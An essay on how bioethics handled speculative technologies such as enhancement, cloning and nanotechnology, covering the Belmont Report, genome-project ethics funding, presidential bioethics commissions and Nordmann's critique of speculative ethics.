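# How bioethics handled speculative technologies, and what AI ethics took from it

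## What bioethics is, and five technologies it took up early

Bioethics is the academic and advisory field that studies moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. It became established in the United States around 1970, with research centres and journals, and government commissions soon followed. Most of its early work concerned existing practices in hospitals and laboratories, including experiments on people who had not agreed to them, machines that kept unconscious patients breathing, and treatments too scarce for everyone who needed them. But from the beginning, some bioethicists also wrote about technologies that did not yet exist or that hardly anyone used, such as cloning children, genetically improving them, greatly extending human life, freezing patients in the hope of reviving them later, and transplanting animal organs into humans. This work is called speculative bioethics,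 and it has left half a century of forecasts and recommendations that we can now check.

### Machines and scandals

In 1952, during a polio epidemic in Copenhagen, the anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen developed the first practical artificial ventilator. It could keep air moving through a patient whose brain had stopped working, which made heartbeat and breathing less reliable signs of whether someone had died. In 1960 the kidney specialist Belding Scribner devised a shunt that made regular dialysis possible. There were more patients than machines, so a committee in Seattle chose who would be treated. *Life* magazine described its deliberations in a 1962 article titled "They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies". Surgeons transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954 and a heart in 1967. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a definition of brain death, which also made it easier to obtain organs. The Hastings Center's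 *Bioethics Timeline*, compiled by a committee of bioethics scholars, lists all of these as founding events.

A series of research scandals came to light in the same years. In a 1966 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthesiologist, described 22 "unethical or questionably ethical" studies. In one, researchers had infected mentally disabled children at a state school with hepatitis. In another, researchers had injected cancer cells into hospital patients who did not have cancer.

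The worst case became public six years later. In 1932 the US Public Health Service had begun recording the course of untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It enrolled 600 men, 399 of whom had syphilis, according to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and offered them free examinations, meals and burial insurance. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. A Detroit physician objected by letter in 1965 and got no reply. After Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Service, also complained, it reviewed the study and decided to continue until every participant had died, so that it could perform autopsies. Buxtun gave the story to the press, the Associated Press ran it in July 1972, and the government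 ended the study that November.

Bioethics was already a field before the Tuskegee scandal. The Hastings Center, the first institution devoted to the subject, dates from 1969, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University from 1971. The biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter and the founders of the Kennedy Institute coined the word independently around 1970. Potter meant an ethic for managing the earth's biological resources so that humans would survive. The Georgetown founders meant the scrutiny of medicine and biological research, and the Georgetown meaning became the standard one. Tuskegee gave the new field an official role by leading Congress to pass the National Research Act in July 1974, which set up a National Commission to say how researchers should treat human subjects.

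By the early 1980s bioethicists were doing three kinds of work: writing scholarship, consulting in hospitals, and advising governments through bioethics commissions. The scholarship has grown very large. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science* (Żuradzki, Bystranowski and Dranseika 2025) collected everything that seven leading journals published between 1971 and early 2021, a total of 19,488 texts. In hospitals, the idea of ethics committees spread after 1976, when the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, to have her ventilator disconnected, pending review by such a committee. A 1982 handbook by Albert Jonsen, Mark Siegler and William Winslade gave consultants a routine for setting out the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the patient's quality of life and the surrounding circumstances before advising.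 Consultants advise on actual patients, so arguments about technologies that do not yet exist appear almost entirely in the work of the journals and the commissions.

### The Belmont Report and the four principles

The National Commission had eleven members, and the law required that exactly five of them be researchers who worked with human subjects. They met monthly, in public, and issued ten reports. The Belmont Report, which appeared on April 18, 1979, was the least specific of the ten and has lasted best in teaching and argument. It is named after the conference centre where the commissioners spent four days in February 1976. The US health department (HHS) still carries the full text online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

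The commissioners thought existing codes of research ethics were lists of rules that could conflict and were hard to apply, so they wanted more general principles from which rules could be derived and criticised. They settled on three. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximising possible benefits and minimising possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits; the commissioners cited Tuskegee here, because the study had used poor, rural Black men to investigate a disease that was not confined to them. In practice, respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits, and justice requires fair procedures for choosing subjects.

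In the same year the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who had helped draft Belmont, and the ethicist James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook for all of medicine. Its four principles are respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (the duty not to harm) and justice. Listing non-maleficence separately is a change in organization, since Belmont already includes "do not harm" as a rule under beneficence. Replacing "respect for persons" with "respect for autonomy" is a change in substance. Belmont's principle covers the protection of people who cannot decide for themselves, while the textbook's is narrower and leaves most of that protection to the other principles. Judging cases by these four principles is called principlism, and writers on AI ethics later borrowed the method.

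Principlism does not rank its principles in a fixed order. Someone using it works out what each principle requires in a given case and weighs those requirements when they conflict. Even a single principle can lead to conflicting requirements. In the Belmont Report's example, respect for persons seems to require that prisoners be free to volunteer for research, but also that they be protected from volunteering under pressure. The report concedes that its principles will not always settle a dispute.

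The commissioners' tools are also hard to apply to speculative technologies, because they were designed for experiments proposed on identifiable people. The commissioners wanted reviewers to separate the probability of a harm from its size, and to check the investigator's estimates against known facts and other studies. There are no such studies of a technology that does not exist, and often there is nobody to ask for consent. The commissioners gave only one sentence to the need for society to recognise the longer-term risks of new medical and social procedures, and they left experiments on society as a whole to a successor body.

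### Five technologies

The men at Tuskegee suffered a present harm, meaning one that is already happening and that observers can document. A speculative harm depends on a technology, a use or a social effect that has not yet occurred. The Institute of Medicine, then the medical arm of the US national academies, made a similar distinction in its *Executive Summary* (1995) to a study of public ethics bodies. It said that abuse of research subjects had required immediate attention, whereas concern about the possibilities of genetic technology had grown more gradually.

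This slower kind of concern appeared early. In September 1972, two months after the Tuskegee story broke, the philosopher Hans Jonas told a congress in Los Angeles that modern technology had changed the ethical question itself. In *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), he argued that earlier ethical systems had not had to face anything like it. The next year, a panel at the US National Institutes of Health reported on the social and ethical implications of a fully implantable, plutonium-powered artificial heart, which no patient had ever received. The 1974 Act gave the National Commission, alongside its work on consent and prisoners, a "Special Study" of the implications of advances in research, which was Senator Walter Mondale's idea.

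Five technologies drew much of the speculative argument that followed, and they were at very different distances from use when it began.

*Enhancement* is an intervention meant to improve a healthy person's capacities rather than treat disease. Pharmacies already stocked one kind, stimulants, in the 1970s, but genetic enhancement was still hypothetical. Żuradzki and colleagues note that bioethicists discussed it widely for years before it was practically possible. Scientists first edited the genes of human embryos, which were non-viable, in 2015. In the seven journals Żuradzki and colleagues studied, enhancement's average share of the text rose from 0.03% in the late 1970s to 0.97% in 2016–20, the largest relative growth of any topic.

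Bioethicists worried about *life extension* in the sense of slowing ageing itself so that people live well beyond the present human lifespan, rather than preventing early deaths. Researchers had known since the 1930s that underfed rats could live longer, but when the ethical debate began, nobody had shown that any treatment slowed ageing in people.

*Cryonics* is the preservation of a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Its supporters froze their first patient in 1967, so the practice existed almost from the start of the debate, but no one has yet been able to revive a patient.

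*Reproductive cloning* means putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, to create a child. When scientists and theologians began to argue about it in the late 1960s, biologists had cloned frogs but no mammals. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996.

*Xenotransplantation* is the transplanting of living cells, tissues or organs from one species to another, here from animals to people. It was the most developed of the five. Surgeons had put chimpanzee kidneys into several patients in the 1960s, and one lived for nine months, but most attempts failed because of rejection, and routine use was a long way off.

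### Testing a forecast

A forecast about any of these technologies can be right or wrong separately about when the technology will arrive, how people will use it, and whether it will cause the harm they fear. The artificial heart is an example. Surgeons in Utah implanted one, the Jarvik-7, in December 1982, and the patient lived for 112 days. Hospitals have mostly used such devices to keep patients alive until a human heart is available, rather than as the permanent replacement that the 1973 panel had been asked to consider. The feared harm from radiation did not occur because the device did not run on plutonium.

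The third question often has no answer, because if a technology never arrives, the forecast that it would cause harm is never tested. Counting that forecast as refuted would be a mistake, though a smaller one than counting it as confirmed.

### Testing a recommendation

Recommendations need their own three questions: were they adopted, were they obeyed, and can anyone show that they had an effect?

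Adoption is the easiest measure to establish. *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission*, a study by the policy research organisation RAND, tracked how the president, Congress, foreign governments and others responded to the 120 recommendations in that later commission's six reports. But a commission can do well on one measure and badly on another. In 1981 the President's Commission, which succeeded the National Commission, proposed a uniform legal definition of death. Most states quickly accepted it, but philosophers have disparaged the reasoning behind it ever since. The Institute of Medicine's *Criteria for Success* (1995) treats this case as a success because the commission's task was to settle a policy problem, but it expresses doubt that any scoring system for such bodies could command general agreement. In *Bioethics Commissions* (1995), a background paper for the same study, the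 sociologist Bradford Gray pointed out that a commission's apparent success also depends on when one looks, since a settlement may unravel and a rejected report may shape debate decades later. Politicians also sometimes appoint a commission as a substitute for acting.

Having rules does not guarantee that researchers follow them. American judges drew up the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules on consent, after trying Nazi doctors. In 1953 the US Secretary of Defense adopted a slightly revised version for all research involving military personnel, but the memorandum was top secret, so few of the researchers it bound can have read it.

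The National Commission has about the best claim to have had practical effects. *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook‐Deegan, 2017) says that its reports "were translated into regulations", and one can follow the path from a recommendation to a rule to a form that a researcher has to fill in. Other claims are weaker. The same paper credits *Splicing Life*, a 1982 report on human genetic engineering by the President's Commission, as the basis for a federal committee on recombinant DNA. But that committee had existed since 1974, so the report can at most have changed what it did. The Institute of Medicine judged *Splicing Life* an educational success that produced no new laws and was never meant to.

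### Why effects are hard to show

If bioethicists warn of a harm, a government acts on the warning, and the harm does not occur, an observer cannot tell from the outcome whether the action prevented the harm or the harm was never coming. A warning that led a government to prevent a harm will therefore look like a false alarm in hindsight, and people who raised a false alarm can take credit for preventing a harm.

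"The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", Jonas wrote in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. He thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had turned out well. He was right about that, but if we accept his point without limit, we can never judge a warning wrong, because its defenders can always say it prevented the disaster that didn't happen.

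A little arithmetic shows how much an uneventful outcome can tell us. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks at the outcome, that the harm was on its way, and *e* the probability that the action taken would have stopped it. Given that no harm occurred, the probability that the action prevented a real one is

*pe* / (*pe* + 1 − *p*).

If the action was certain to work (*e* = 1), this probability equals *p*, and the observer has learned nothing. If *p* and *e* are both one half, it falls to one third. It never rises above *p*. So the absence of a harm cannot by itself support the claim that the harm was coming, and if the response was weak, it counts somewhat against that claim. For example, no patient's family suffered from the plutonium heart's radiation, but that alone cannot show whether the panel protected them or the engineering would have failed anyway.

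In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics alleged that regulators had acted against an environmental or health risk that was not real. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed some measure and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was absent. Four cases met both conditions: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The four false alarms also did harm, and the response to swine flu caused some deaths.

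This is reassuring about precaution in general, but less so for bioethics. The strict definition keeps the count low by excluding every alarm that led to no regulation and every case on which scientists still disagree. Toxicologists can also keep testing a sweetener whatever regulators decide. Until someone clones a child or sells an enhancement, there is no comparable test for the fear that a cloned child would grow up in the shadow of the person it was copied from, or that enhancement would split society into two classes.

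One can look for places where the warning had less force. If one country banned a practice and another did not, one can check whether the harm appeared in the second. One can also ask whether anyone was ready and able to go ahead when the ban came in, because a rule against something nobody could do has prevented very little so far. When a scientist ignores the rule, as happened in China in 2018 with the first gene-edited babies, the outcome also gives some evidence of what the rule had been preventing.

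## How funders, commissions and journals chose the questions

The agencies that funded research, the politicians who appointed commissions and the editors of journals largely decided which speculative harms bioethicists studied, with companies playing a smaller part. Critics have long argued that this drew the field towards new technology and away from diseases that were already killing people.

### The genome project's ethics money

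In October 1988 James Watson, the new head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a press conference that the project would spend part of its budget on studying its own effects on society. The project aimed to map and sequence all human DNA, and the Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) put its cost at about $3 billion over 15 years. The work Watson promised became known as ELSI research, for ethical, legal and social implications. Jean McEwen, who later directed the ELSI programme, thought it had begun "almost as an afterthought", according to the NIH's genome institute (NHGRI, 2014).

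The share of the NIH genome centre's budget set aside for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the Human Genome Project's other sponsor, gave 3% after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a 1989 hearing for having set nothing aside. In 1993 Congress required the NIH by law to set aside "not less than 5 percent". *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) puts the NIH funding at $1.57 million in 1990 and about $22 million in 2020. It was $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The money was little beside the cost of sequencing, but it suddenly made the NIH the largest public funder of bioethics research in the world, as Zwart, Landeweerd and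 van Rooij note in *Adapt or perish?* (2014).

The money went to academics who won competitive grants to study the implications of genetics. A 1990 call for proposals listed nine areas, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, genetic counselling, reproductive decisions and past misuses of genetics. Enhancement was not one of them. Most of the questions were about near-term practice, such as what an insurer or employer might do with the result of a genetic test that existed or soon would. So the largest fund in the field does not by itself explain why bioethicists wrote so much about designing people.

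It is harder to say whether researchers could criticise the science that funded them. At first, a working group of outside experts steered the programme and drafted policy options. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in February 1996, complaining of interference. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, had vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Collins denied silencing the group but said it needed some limits, since it was "not a free-standing commission". Troy Duster, the sociologist who stood in for Andrews, asked why the split between sequencing and social consequences should be 95 to 5 rather than 50 to 50. Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy ordered an outside review, and by 1997 the working group no longer existed. The panels that followed mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities.

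Andrews also recalled Watson saying, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". He would have liked the former child star Shirley Temple Black to lead it. This is the recollection of someone who had left the programme in a quarrel, and Watson may have been joking. But Dolan and colleagues found that both insiders and outsiders regarded the ethics money as a political tax that Watson paid to get on with the science.

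Defenders of the ELSI programme, including Dolan and colleagues, credit its research with helping to bring about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, providing evidence that contributed to the Supreme Court's ruling against Myriad Genetics on gene patents, and improving consent forms for genomic studies. They also say that almost no literature on the social impact of new technologies existed before the programme. Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds, and the claim about the Act is modest, since many others were lobbying for the same law. The Act also makes the original forecast of discrimination harder to test. Dolan and colleagues also have criticisms, however. They think bodies outside the NIH should make national science policy, and they suspect that an institute committed to bringing genomics into the clinic may not prioritise research with no clinical use.

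### Advising a president

Before ELSI, governments mostly got ethical advice by appointing a commission. In Britain, health ministers set up a committee on embryology under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, four years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation. American commissions have changed their names with almost every president, but *A Broader Bioethics* (Schwartz 2017) emphasises how alike they have been. The president or a designee picks the members, usually twelve to fifteen at a time, and self-described bioethicists have always been a minority. The government pays, often sets the first question, and then leaves the members to deliberate, which protects their independence but also makes their advice easy to ignore.

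Bill Clinton created the National Bioethics Advisory Commission by executive order in October 1995, after an inquiry into Cold War radiation experiments on Americans. An earlier committee, set up by Congress in the late 1980s, had failed because legislators deadlocked over abortion and appointments. Clinton's order made the protection of research subjects and the use of genetic information the first priorities. The commission could take suggestions from Congress and the public, but it needed approval from a White House science council for any topic it chose itself. One of the four criteria for further topics was how much interest the federal government had in the issue.

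The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *1996-1997 Annual Report* (1998) lists eighteen members. Harold Shapiro, the president of Princeton University, was the chair. The members included James Childress, co-author of the four principles; the molecular biologist Carol Greider; the head of a mental health charity; and the chief business officer of a genetics company.

George W. Bush's President's Council on Bioethics had a different brief. Bush announced the council in August 2001, in a televised speech on stem cell funding. In his order that November, he listed as its first task a "fundamental inquiry" into the human and moral significance of advances in biomedicine. He also told members to set out competing moral positions fully rather than strive for consensus. The chair was Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who had argued against human cloning for three decades. The other members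 included the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, the philosopher Michael Sandel, the newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer and several scientists. One result of this brief was *Beyond Therapy*, the council's 2003 report on enhancement.

In February 2004, the White House replaced two council members who had supported cloning embryos for research, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. Critics expected the three new members to side with Kass. Blackburn accused the administration in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of distorting scientific advice for political ends, and Kass replied in the *Washington Post* that politics had played no part in the changes. The Obama White House closed the council in 2009, saying it wanted more practical advice.

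Clinton's commission had no comparable public dispute, though nearly a year passed between the order and the appointments. The lack of a dispute is weak evidence that the commission was balanced, since members who share a way of arguing have less to quarrel about. The two bodies also neglected similar topics. Schwartz found that over forty years American commissions wrote overwhelmingly about research on human subjects and new biotechnologies, and very little about access to care, mental health, HIV/AIDS or health disparities. He mentions a few exceptions, including the Bush council's report on caring for the elderly and one on Ebola from Obama's commission.

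### How ends dropped out of the debate

The sociologist John Evans gave the best-known explanation of how commissions came to argue in the same way. For *Playing God?* (2002) he collected writings on human genetic engineering published between 1959 and 1995 and traced who cited whom. In the 1960s the debate was about ends. Some eminent biologists hoped to take charge of human evolution, and theologians such as Paul Ramsey replied by asking what purposes human beings ought to serve. By the 1990s the most influential authors took a few ends for granted, such as relieving suffering and respecting people's choices, and argued about whether a technique would serve them safely.

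Evans thinks professional competition caused the change. Theologians had challenged the scientists' right to decide, and scientists feared that the public would respond through Congress. An expert commission was a safer place for the scientists to argue. Officials who acted on a commission's advice had to justify it to citizens of many religions and none, so they liked principlism, which offered a short list of widely accepted ends and something close to a calculation. Its practitioners became a profession, and theologians who kept talking about human purposes lost influence. In 1980, for instance, three American religious leaders wrote to President Carter about the dangers of genetic engineering and of people playing God. On Evans's reading, the President's Commission answered in *Splicing Life* by turning most of their worry into questions about consequences.

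In *The History and Future of Bioethics* (2012), Evans argued that bioethicists' authority in public policy depends on their claim to speak for values the public shares, and that religious conservatives had begun to dispute that claim. He proposed that bioethicists use social science to find out which values the public holds.

There are good replies to parts of Evans's argument. Many early bioethicists had trained as theologians, and Childress was a professor of religious studies when Clinton appointed him. Evans can answer that such people succeeded by arguing in secular terms, but that would mean some of the theologians he counts as displaced had only changed their vocabulary. Commissions also have to produce advice that a divided country can use. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the National Commission, recalled that its members often agreed on what to do about a case while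 giving different reasons. On his account, they reached agreement by working through cases, and relied less on a short list of principles than Evans supposes.

Evans's account also fits the 1980s and 1990s better than what followed. The Bush council discussed ends for years at the president's invitation. Fisher (2021), in *Enhancing ‘Human Nature’*, argues that enhancement brought questions about human nature and purpose back into mainstream bioethics. If Fisher is right, one of the field's most speculative subjects reopened the debate that Evans says the commissions had closed.

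### Scientists' forecasts and companies' money

Another criticism is that bioethicists adopt scientists' expectations along with their topics. The sociologist Adam Hedgecoe (2010) examined this idea in *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations* by reading 52 articles on the ethics of pharmacogenetics, the use of genetic tests to develop and prescribe drugs. Bioethicists had written or co-written 38 of them. Of those 38, 20 argued for a position or recommended something, though by his count only 13 made more than a cursory attempt. The rest surveyed possible issues. He saw no shift from surveys to arguments over about ten years, although one might be expected as a subject matures.

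Scientists had also usually raised the issues first. The geneticist Arno Motulsky had written about race, privacy and stigma in 1978, and other scientists returned to them in 1999, a year before any bioethicist in the sample wrote about them. Hedgecoe also found the bioethicists too ready to believe in the technology. At least nine of the articles cited a 1998 review of harmful drug reactions as a reason to develop pharmacogenetics, although the review never mentions genetics. The bioethicists mostly ignored a later study suggesting that better prescribing could prevent about two-thirds of such reactions without any genetic test. Some promised more than Klaus Lindpaintner of the drug company Roche, who had found "little substance" behind talk of a revolution.

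Hedgecoe's explanation is that bioethicists need the technology to arrive, because without it nobody needs their advice. He compares this to regulatory capture, in which regulators gradually adopt the outlook of those they regulate. He offers the explanation cautiously, from a single case, and his evidence is mixed. Scientists may raise an issue first simply because they hear of the technology first. His sample also leaves out books and commission reports, which might contain longer arguments, and it includes sceptics such as the philosopher Ruth Chadwick, who questioned the promises as early as 1999. He does show convincingly that much of this literature gave poor early warning, since it mainly repeated warnings that the developers had already given.

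Hedgecoe did not think money explained his case, because the bioethicists' funding came from varied sources. Carl Elliott, a physician and philosopher at the University of Minnesota, is more worried about its influence. In *Six Problems with Pharma-Funded Bioethics* (2004) and other essays, he criticised bioethicists and their centres for taking money from the drug industry. In one incident, Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, stopped its annual gift to the Hastings Center after the Center's journal ran essays critical of antidepressants in 2000, one of them by Elliott. The gift had not prevented the journal from publishing the essays, but losing a donor over one issue gives a centre a reason to be careful about the next.

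A task force of American bioethicists had defended such work in 2002. It argued that companies make decisions with moral consequences, and that outside advice is legitimate if the advisers disclose the relationship and protect their independence. This reasonably answers the worry that a fee will bias an opinion. It is a weaker answer to the worry that companies influence the choice of subject, because nobody has to disclose an article they decided not to write. But Elliott's evidence consists of cases and does not show how much of the field's agenda companies influenced.

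### What the journals printed

Journals and the press both reward novelty. *Living apart together* (Rennie and Mupenda, 2008) describes a "fashion cycle" in which stem cells, enhancement and face transplants pushed aside older subjects such as dialysis and life support. A journal's format can speed up this cycle. The *American Journal of Bioethics* prints a main article with several short commentaries, so one editorial decision can produce many texts on one subject. That journal supplied 27% of the texts that *Half a century of bioethics and philosophy of medicine* (Bystranowski, Dranseika and Żuradzki, 2022) used to map the field.

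Researchers asked 27 academics to name the key journals, then ran the texts of the top seven through an algorithm that groups words that tend to appear together, which produced 91 usable topics. Enhancement had grown rapidly since the late 1970s, but only to the size of an ordinary topic. Over the half-century, topics' shares of the text ranged from 0.28% for sport to 1.86% for insurance, which had three times the share of enhancement.

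In a 2025 study, Żuradzki and colleagues grouped enhancement with four related topics: changing the germline (DNA that passes to descendants), genetics in general, duties to future children, and ecology, which includes reviving extinct species. The five topics made up about 3.6% of the text in the 2010s. The researchers traced 10,946 citations to indexed journals from the 1,360 papers most typical of these topics. Of those citations, 49.6% went to science and medicine journals, 28% to bioethics journals and 8% to philosophy journals.

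The researchers checked what the citations were for, because the first figure suggests a field that keeps up with science. They took a random sample of 100 citations to science and medicine journals. Of these, 41 were to pieces that were not research, often editorials. Of the other 59, 40 supported a specific empirical claim, and only 20 of those claims concerned bioscience. The most cited item from any science journal was a 2015 policy article in *Science* that called for caution over editing embryos. It had 22 citations, while a philosophical paper by Julian Savulescu, arguing that parents should select the best children they can, had 80. Writers on enhancement cited biomedical papers that were, on average, about as old as those cited in bioethics generally.

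About a fifth of the sampled citations supported a specific claim in bioscience. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Żuradzki and colleagues apply that share to all citations in the 1,360 papers, which seems too generous. Only half of those citations went to science and medicine journals, so the overall share is closer to a tenth, unless articles in other journals supplied more bioscience than one would expect.

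They conclude that much of the enhancement debate reflects "science-fictional habits of mind", but the citation counts support only a weaker claim. Authors can learn a great deal from papers they don't cite, or cite papers they haven't read, and a moral argument about choosing children's traits may need few laboratory results. The researchers did not read a comparison sample from, say, work on the end of life, so it is unclear whether a fifth is low for bioethics. In the enhancement papers, 25.5% of citations were to biomedical research journals, compared with 7.6% across all seven journals. The counts also can't show why authors chose the subject, who paid them, or whether anyone in government listened.

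### Infectious disease and global health

In 2005, two articles in the journal *Bioethics* sharpened the charge that the field had neglected more urgent subjects. Michael Selgelid's *Ethics and Infectious Disease* compared the field's priorities to the "10/90 divide", in which about a tenth of medical research money is said to go to the diseases that cause 90% of the world's disease burden. Infectious diseases kill enormous numbers of people, mostly the poor, and raise hard questions about quarantine and liberty. Yet Selgelid said bioethicists had written much more about abortion, euthanasia, genetics and cloning.

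Leslie Francis, Margaret Battin and colleagues, in *How Infectious Diseases Got Left Out*, argued that neglecting infectious disease had shaped the basic ideas of bioethics. Informed consent, for example, developed around patients whose choices mainly affect themselves. Someone with tuberculosis may be both a victim of the disease and a danger to others, and a theory that started from such patients would have been different.

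The dates make it unlikely that speculative technology caused the original gap. Bioethics formed around 1970, when many doctors in rich countries thought antibiotics and vaccines had largely beaten infection. *On pandemics and the duty to care* (2006) recounts that the American Medical Association had told physicians since the 1840s to face epidemics even at the risk of their lives, but dropped that duty from its code in the 1970s. Epidemiologists turned to chronic disease in the same post-war period, according to *Integrating infectious diseases into life course epidemiology* (2025), although they had no enhancement debate to distract them. In the late 1970s, enhancement took up far too little space in bioethics journals to have displaced other topics.

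Bioethicists later wrote more about the neglected subjects too. They wrote a good deal about AIDS in the 1980s. Battin, Francis and two co-authors turned their argument into a book, *Patient as Victim and Vector*, in 2009, and the publisher reissued it in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Borovečki (2022), in a review of the book, thought governments would have handled the pandemic's problems differently if more people had read it. *Global health ethics*, a review of work published between 1977 and 2015, found 172 publications that used the term. All but one appeared after 1998, and the number peaked in 2011. The count misses earlier work under other names, such as the fierce 1990s dispute over placebo trials of HIV drugs in poor countries. Of the 172 publications, 88% had authors only from rich countries.

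Speculative topics mostly grew in the journals without displacing the neglected ones, because publishers can add pages. Grants and commissioners' time are harder to expand. Fabi and Goldberg (2022), in *Bioethics, (Funding) Priorities, and the Perpetuation of Injustice*, argue that funders' preference for genetics, neuroethics and other new technology harms people of colour, because it leaves less support for questions such as why so many Black women in the United States die in childbirth. In *Integrating equity work throughout bioethics* (2022), an NIH-funded neuroethics group, which benefits from the present arrangement, endorsed their call for more equal funding.

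ELSI money is a poor example of direct displacement, however. It came out of the genome budget, which without Watson's promise would probably have paid for more sequencing, not for studies of maternal deaths. ELSI grants may have displaced other work indirectly by supporting scholars' training and giving them reasons to stay in genetics, but nobody knows what they would have studied otherwise.

The evidence is clearer for commissions. In early 1997, President Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission was working on the protection of research subjects and the use of stored human tissue. After the news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, Clinton gave the commission ninety days to advise on cloning people. The commission reported that this put its original agenda on hold for several months. That agenda covered research already being done on people every day, whereas nobody had yet cloned a child.

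## The dispute over studying technologies that do not yet exist

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had no agreed way to decide whether cloning deserved three months that would otherwise have gone to its work on protecting research subjects. Ten years later, philosophers began to argue directly about such choices, starting with nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. At the time, people were promising far more than laboratories could do.

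### The nanotechnology debate

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines small enough to build things atom by atom, and warned that self-copying ones might turn the world into "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy revived the fear in *Wired* in 2000. Two years later, a report sponsored by the US government predicted that nanotechnology would merge with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, which might allow direct communication between brains. The report's editors asked for an ethics programme much like the genome project's. Schick (2014) recounts in *Lessons for the Future?* that the report put human enhancement at the centre of the new field of nanoethics, which got its own journal in 2007.

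Nanotechnology companies were mostly developing tiny particles and fibres for electronics, textiles and cosmetics. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones think that grey goo, the scenario in which self-copying machines multiply out of control, probably took up attention that ethicists could have given to duller questions, such as whether the particles are toxic. They don't measure this, but by 2004 Drexler himself was trying to persuade people to drop the idea, having accepted that manufacturing at this scale did not need self-copying machines.

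Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, drafted the European Union's answer to the American report. He then wrote a critique of the whole debate for the first issue of the new journal.

### From "if" to "then"

*If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes how a remote possibility can become a duty to support a research programme without any evidence that the programme will work. The first step, which Nordmann considers legitimate, is to say that if medicine could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. This is true whether or not medicine will ever be able to do it. Someone then adds that we had better settle the question now, or we will be unprepared for the treatment. The "if" has now almost disappeared, since people do not usually prepare for things they regard as imaginary. Finally, anyone who doubts that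 the research will succeed soon enough to matter is accused of letting people die.

Nordmann described several ways in which writers stop treating a future technology as hypothetical. Some extend a trend. Paralysed patients with brain implants could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 in 2006, and the draft minutes of one workshop suggested that at this rate they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Others describe the future technology as a continuation of older ones. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan said that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were all attempts "to transcend our nature". Nordmann replied that plumbing helps people live with their bodies' limits but does not remove them. Still others shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2006 that anyone who assumed there would be no human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 was making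 a big assumption that might be false, so the alternative deserved consideration. Nordmann objected that being unsure whether something is impossible is a poor reason to take it seriously.

Two of these examples have turned out worse for Nordmann than he would have expected. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The workshop was therefore right about the direction of progress, though it got the date wrong. The implants decode attempted movements of the mouth and throat, so Nordmann was still right that nobody has learned to transmit thoughts. AI has also advanced so far since 2006 that Bostrom's modest request for consideration now looks plainly reasonable. Nordmann had shown that the arguments for the forecasts were bad, but the forecasts could still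 turn out to be true.

Nordmann objected that speculative ethics wastes attention, because "ethical concern is a scarce resource". While ethicists discussed thought-controlled machines, surgeons were already putting electrodes into patients' brains to relieve tremor and severe depression, and switching these electrodes on or off could alter a patient's mood. Nordmann thought this deserved the attention instead. He blamed opponents of enhancement as much as its supporters, because a long refutation of an imaginary technology also makes it look real. He contrasted this with the response to global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

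Nordmann gives no figures to show that ethical concern is scarce. It is scarcer on commissions than in journals, which can add pages, and Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, points out that many who wrote about enhancement have also worked on vaccine distribution and infectious disease. King and colleagues go further than Nordmann and treat the choice of topic as a matter of distributive justice, since time spent on cryonics is time not spent on famine, war and health inequalities. But they do not show that philosophers who gave up cryonics would do useful work on famine instead.

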